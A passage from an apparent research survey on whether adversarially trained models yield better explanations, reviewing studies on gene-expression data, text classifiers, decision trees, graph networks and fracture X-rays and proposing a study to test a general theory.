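For photographs, researchers use limits such as 8/255 because people can barely see changes of that size. Other data often have no natural limit. In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) trained networks to recognise cell types from the activity of many genes, and had to find a limit by trial and error. They chose values of 1 to 1.2, which lowered accuracy but left groups of similar cells intact in a two-dimensional plot. If they scaled every gene to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, the attack could move each gene by a full standard deviation, compared with about an eighth of a standard deviation for a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

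Words can't be changed slightly, so attacks on text usually swap them for synonyms. If each of 20 words has 10 possible substitutes, there are $11^{20}-1$ altered versions, or about $7\times10^{20}$. No attack can try them all, and some change the text's meaning, which may change the correct answer.

Explanations are also harder to judge on some kinds of data. Anyone can see whether an explanation map covers a dog, but only a chemist can say whether it covers the right part of a molecule, and for some genes nobody knows the answer. Finally, the attacker may be unrealistic, since hardly anyone would tamper with gene activity in a cell. Robustness there mostly means tolerance of measurement error.

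### Text: more robust predictions, but not always steadier explanations

Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, trained four kinds of network to classify film reviews, news and questions. They used two older designs, an LSTM (which reads one word after another) and a convolutional network, and two transformers, BERT and DeBERTa, that had already learned from large amounts of text. They generated adversarial examples with two synonym attacks, TextFooler and PWWS. To measure explanation stability, they ranked the words of each text by integrated gradients before and after the attack and computed how well the rankings agreed. Four datasets and two attacks give eight comparisons between adversarial and ordinary training for each network.

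| Network | Accuracy under attack rose | Agreement rose | Agreement unchanged | Agreement fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 8 of 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Convolutional | 8 of 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 8 of 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| DeBERTa | 8 of 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Adversarial training made predictions more robust every time, but explanations became more stable in only 14 of 32 comparisons and less stable in 12. The architecture seems to matter, although several of the changes are as small as 0.01.

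Chen and Ji then gave every word $x_i$ a learned importance $\phi_{x_i}$ between 0 and 1, and penalised differences between a word and the substitute $x_i'$ that an attack had chosen:

$$\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x_i'}\lvert\phi_{x_i}-\phi_{x_i'}\rvert.$$

With this addition, both agreement and accuracy under attack were higher than with ordinary adversarial training in all 32 comparisons. For the LSTM on film reviews, removing the penalty lowered accuracy under attack from 17.8% to 10.0%. However, the network also multiplies each word's input by its importance, so the penalty changes the network's inputs as well as its explanations. The gain in robustness therefore can't be attributed to better explanations alone.

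Results on faithfulness depend on the attack used in training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT against two attacks, one that replaces words with near-synonyms from a list and one that replaces them with words predicted by a language model. They used LIME to explain the model's predictions on 1,000 texts per dataset, deleted up to ten of the most important words from each text, and recorded the average fall in the model's confidence. A larger fall means a better faithfulness score.

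| Training of BERT | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8 | 33.4 | 12.8 |
| Against synonyms | 10.7 | 34.3 | 13.2 |
| Against language-model substitutes | 9.1 | 32.2 | 11.1 |

Each kind of training made BERT more resistant to the attack used in that training. On IMDB, the synonym attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, and the language-model attack's fell from 76.6% to 48.3%. But only training against the synonym attack improved the deletion score on all three datasets. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the scores were close to zero or negative regardless of the training. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable.

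In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) disagree. They adversarially trained 32 BERT and RoBERTa models, covering four datasets and four attacks, and concluded that the effect on fidelity is inconsistent. To measure fidelity, they masked words in order of importance until the prediction changed, then subtracted the average share of words masked from one. Texts with many masked words are unlike anything the model saw in training, so its predictions on them may have little to do with the quality of the explanation.

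Their figures do show a pattern by dataset. On unaltered texts from two collections of online comments labelled as toxic or not, fidelity rose for all 16 models, by between 11 and 82 percentage points. On film reviews and tweets about climate change, it moved by less than four points in either direction. The large gains are a bad sign, because over 90% of the comments in one toxicity collection are inoffensive, and hiding words in an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic. The original RoBERTa model for the other collection never changed its answer on 94% of comments and had a fidelity of 5.0%. After training against one attack, its fidelity was 86.9%, so masking about an eighth of the words was now usually enough to change its answer.

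All these models classify text. The results may not carry over to models that generate text, whose explanations have to cover a whole sequence of predictions.

### Tables: key genes and small decision models

Researchers can check explanations directly on simulated data because they decide which features matter. Sadria and colleagues simulated 2,700 cells of nine types, with 65 key genes among 1,200. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from as low as 30% to almost 100%. The team then applied six explanation methods, took the 20 most important genes from each and ranked the genes by how many methods selected them. The robust network's list contained more of the true key genes than the standard network's for almost every cell type.

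This is better evidence than a clear-looking picture, but the comparison is flawed because the robust network trained on 5,400 cells, the originals plus an attacked copy of each, while the ordinary network trained only on the originals. Copies with random noise would have been a useful control. On real mouse brain cells, 50 of the 59 top-ranked genes were already known to matter in that cell type or in neuronal development. This result compares the list with known biology but not with an ordinary network's list.

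Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, looked for a property of the data that allows a decision model people can read directly to be both robust and small. Separation, which means that examples with different labels are far apart, makes robustness possible but doesn't guarantee that a small model can be accurate. Suppose every feature is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd. Examples with different labels differ by 2 in at least one feature, so they are well separated when distance is measured by the largest change in any feature. But a decision tree that is right 60% of the time needs at least $0.1\cdot2^d$ nodes for $d$ features, which is about 105,000 for 20 features.

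A stronger condition works. Suppose that features lie between −1 and 1, labels $y$ are −1 or 1, and some non-negative weights $w$ that add up to 1 give $y(w\cdot x)\ge\gamma$ for every example. Then a single feature is always somewhat informative. To see why, pick feature $i$ with probability $w_i$, pick a threshold at random between −1 and 1, and answer 1 if the feature reaches it. The chance of a correct answer is

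$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1+y x_i}{2}=\frac{1+y(w\cdot x)}{2}\ge\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

If a random rule does this well on average, at least one rule does too. This also holds when some examples count more than others, so an algorithm can repeatedly add a rule that helps with the examples the earlier rules got wrong. A vote among roughly $\gamma^{-2}\log(1/\epsilon)$ rules then has an error of at most $\epsilon$, however many features there are.

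The result is a risk score, a short list of conditions with points for each. One such score predicts whether a bank customer will open an account after a marketing call. It gives 4 points if the bank has called before, 2 if the previous call succeeded, 2 if the customer is at least 75, and so on. If the total exceeds 7, the prediction is "yes".

To make the score robust, the algorithm moves every feature of each training example by a fixed amount towards the opposite class. Raising a feature can never lower the total, so this is the worst possible attack of that size. A model that classifies the moved example correctly will also be correct after any smaller change.

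Moshkovitz and colleagues compared this method with three others on 13 datasets. It produced the smallest model on nine and the most robust one on 11, with accuracy within three percentage points of the best on nine. There are reasons for caution:

- On five of the 11 datasets, an ordinary decision tree was equally robust. All features there are 0 or 1 and the trees put their thresholds at 0.5, so the measured distance is 0.5, although no attacker can change a yes/no feature by half.
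- On the diabetes data, the method's accuracy was 65%, the same as always giving the more common answer. A model that ignores its input is as small and robust as possible.
- The theory doesn't explain how small the models are. For census data, $\gamma$ was 0.001 even after the removal of 16% of the examples, so $\gamma^{-2}$ is a million. The actual model had six conditions.

Small models aren't generally more robust either. One competing method, LCPA, also produces risk scores but doesn't account for robustness. Its models were smaller than ordinary decision trees on 11 datasets, but less robust on eight of those. A model can be both small and robust on some datasets, but the training method has to be designed for both.

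### Graphs: attacking the part that the explanation describes

Graph neural networks classify nodes, such as accounts in a payment network, or whole graphs, such as molecules, by passing information along the links between nodes. An attacker can change the nodes' features or the links, and an explanation can highlight either. *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of explanation.

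For 2,926 molecules, either explosives or medicines, they compared each network's explanations with those of an untrained network. A high correlation means that the explanations depend little on what the network has learned. Training against changes to the atoms' features lowered the correlation for the plain gradient from 0.50 to 0.41. Training against changes to an internal layer, which also represent changes to the links between atoms, left it almost unchanged at 0.51. The correlation for GradCAM stayed at 0.47 under both kinds of training. A chemist who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred gradients from the adversarially trained network in 84.6% of choices. The chemist was shown 50 molecules but presumably skipped some, because no whole number of choices out of 50 gives 84.6%.

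On a network of 3,783 Bitcoin accounts, adversarial training made little difference to GNN-Explainer, a method that finds important links. Loveland and colleagues suggest that training has to attack the part of the graph that the explanation describes. The two results for molecules under the plain gradient fit this idea. The Bitcoin result is harder to interpret because the task, explanation method and score all changed at once. Loveland and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how robust any of these networks became. A low correlation with an untrained network doesn't prove that an explanation is good, since pure noise would have an even lower correlation.

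Attacks on explanations also work on graphs. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) made small changes to a graph's links that preserved the prediction but drastically altered the explanation. According to *ATEX-CF* (2026), a 2025 benchmark found that most defences improved interpretability, with trade-offs that depended on the architecture.

### X-rays of broken bones

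X-rays are images too, but specialists can mark where the evidence is. Radiologists in Han and colleagues' study rated whole maps, whereas surgeons in *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025) marked the fractures in 69 images. The researchers retrained only the last layer of six ImageNet networks, five robust and one ordinary, to detect fractures. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step attack with a limit of 4/255, and the share of marked points that fell within the 15% of pixels with the highest attributions. Random maps would cover 15% of the points on average.

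| Network | Accuracy under attack | Gradient | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 87.0% | 62.7% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| Swin | 82.2% | 59.1% | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| NIG | 79.5% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Revisiting | 78.9% | 60.9% | 52.4% | 58.5% |
| Light | 69.4% | 40.5% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 25.8% | 10.6% | – |

Every robust network's maps cover the fractures better than the ordinary network's. Among the five robust networks, the rank correlation between accuracy under attack and coverage is 0.9 for integrated gradients, 0.7 for the gradient and 0.6 for DeepLIFT. With only five networks, even 0.9 could be due to chance. The networks also differ in architecture. Only the last layer was trained on X-rays, so the robustness and the maps both come largely from earlier training on photographs.

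### Five tests for a general theory

A theory for new problems has to specify the explanation measure and the threat model, and predict the direction of the relationship. "Robust models are easier to explain" is too vague, because sparser maps in image classifiers and more even maps in malware detectors could both count as support. The idea from Loveland and colleagues comes closer, because it implies that attacks on links should improve explanations that highlight links, which an experiment could disprove.

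A general theory must also predict whether the link holds between models, within a model, or both. The fracture study compares whole networks, so a hospital that used map coverage to find the X-rays most vulnerable to attack would be relying on a within-model link that the study didn't test. The opposite mistake would be to compare models using a measure suited to comparisons within one model. Masking scores can compare explanation methods on one model, but on one toxicity dataset, BERT scored 30.4% and RoBERTa 11.8% although they classified almost equally well.

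A general theory's predictions must hold for datasets, architectures and training methods that weren't used to build it. In Chen and Ji's study, adversarial training raised agreement between explanations in 10 of 16 comparisons for LSTM and convolutional networks and lowered it in three. For transformers, it raised agreement in four and lowered it in nine, so a theory based only on the other networks would have wrongly predicted that adversarial training usually stabilises transformers' explanations. Robustness can also fail to carry over to new data. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) found that GNNGuard, a defence for graph networks, works well where linked nodes tend to share a label but is fragile where they don't.

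The explanation measure must add information beyond the size of the gradient and the model's score. For input $x$, let $\rho$ be the distance to the decision boundary, $s$ the score gap, $\lVert g\rVert_*$ the dual norm of its gradient, and $m$ the explanation measure. One can then fit

$$\log\rho = a + b\log s - c\log\lVert g\rVert_* + e\,m.$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, $b$ and $c$ are exactly 1 and $e$ is 0, so no explanation measure can add anything. A useful measure needs an $e$ that is clearly different from zero in nonlinear models. Failure can look like success at first. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.6 with robustness and 0.7 with the score gap, and the score gap has a correlation of 0.86 with robustness, the highest value that Ngnawé and colleagues found. With the score gap held constant, the correlation between the measure and robustness is

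$$\frac{0.6-0.7\cdot0.86}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.86^2)}}\approx-0.01.$$

The evenness score for malware detectors may have this problem.

Finally, the measure must stay informative once developers train models to score well on it. Masking-based fidelity fails this requirement, because a model that changed its answer whenever a single word was hidden would have a fidelity of 95% on 20-word texts but would be very easy to attack.

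### A study that could run all five

The researchers would first publish their predictions, stating for each pair of explanation measure and threat model whether the link should be positive, negative or absent, both between and within models. For evenness, they would predict a positive link under a limit on the sum of changes and a negative link under a limit on the largest change.

Researchers could then train models on photographs, film reviews, molecules and a table of yes/no features. For each kind of data, they might use three architectures and five training methods: ordinary training, training with random noise, a penalty on gradient size, and adversarial training under two limits on the perturbation. Training each combination from five random starts would give 75 models per kind of data. Repeated runs of the same combination aren't independent, so a correlation between models has effectively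 15 data points and must exceed about 0.51 to be distinguishable from zero.

For 1,000 inputs per model, researchers would record the score gap, gradient size, explanation measures and smallest successful attack. At least one attack should work without gradients, and all attacks should make only changes that are possible in practice. For example, an attack on the table of yes/no features would switch whole features on or off. Researchers would use each model's averages to test whether the link holds across models, and correlations across each model's inputs to test whether it holds within that model.

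To check whether the results carry over, researchers would fit the formula for $\log\rho$ with one architecture, one training method and one kind of data left out, then use it to predict those cases. They would compare its errors with those of a version that includes only the score gap and gradient size. The explanation measure is useful only if including it reduces the errors.

The experiment would also need models trained to improve the explanation measure without seeing any attacked inputs. Each would be paired with a model that has the same accuracy and the same ratio of score gap to gradient size, but was not trained on the measure. If the trained models score better on the measure but are as easy to attack as their partners, developers could raise their scores without making their models safer. If the models with better scores are also harder to attack, the measure has passed a test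 that existing correlation studies leave out.

Tabular data would be a sensible place to start. Models train on it quickly, and for a small decision tree researchers can calculate the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary, so a weak attack can't distort the result.
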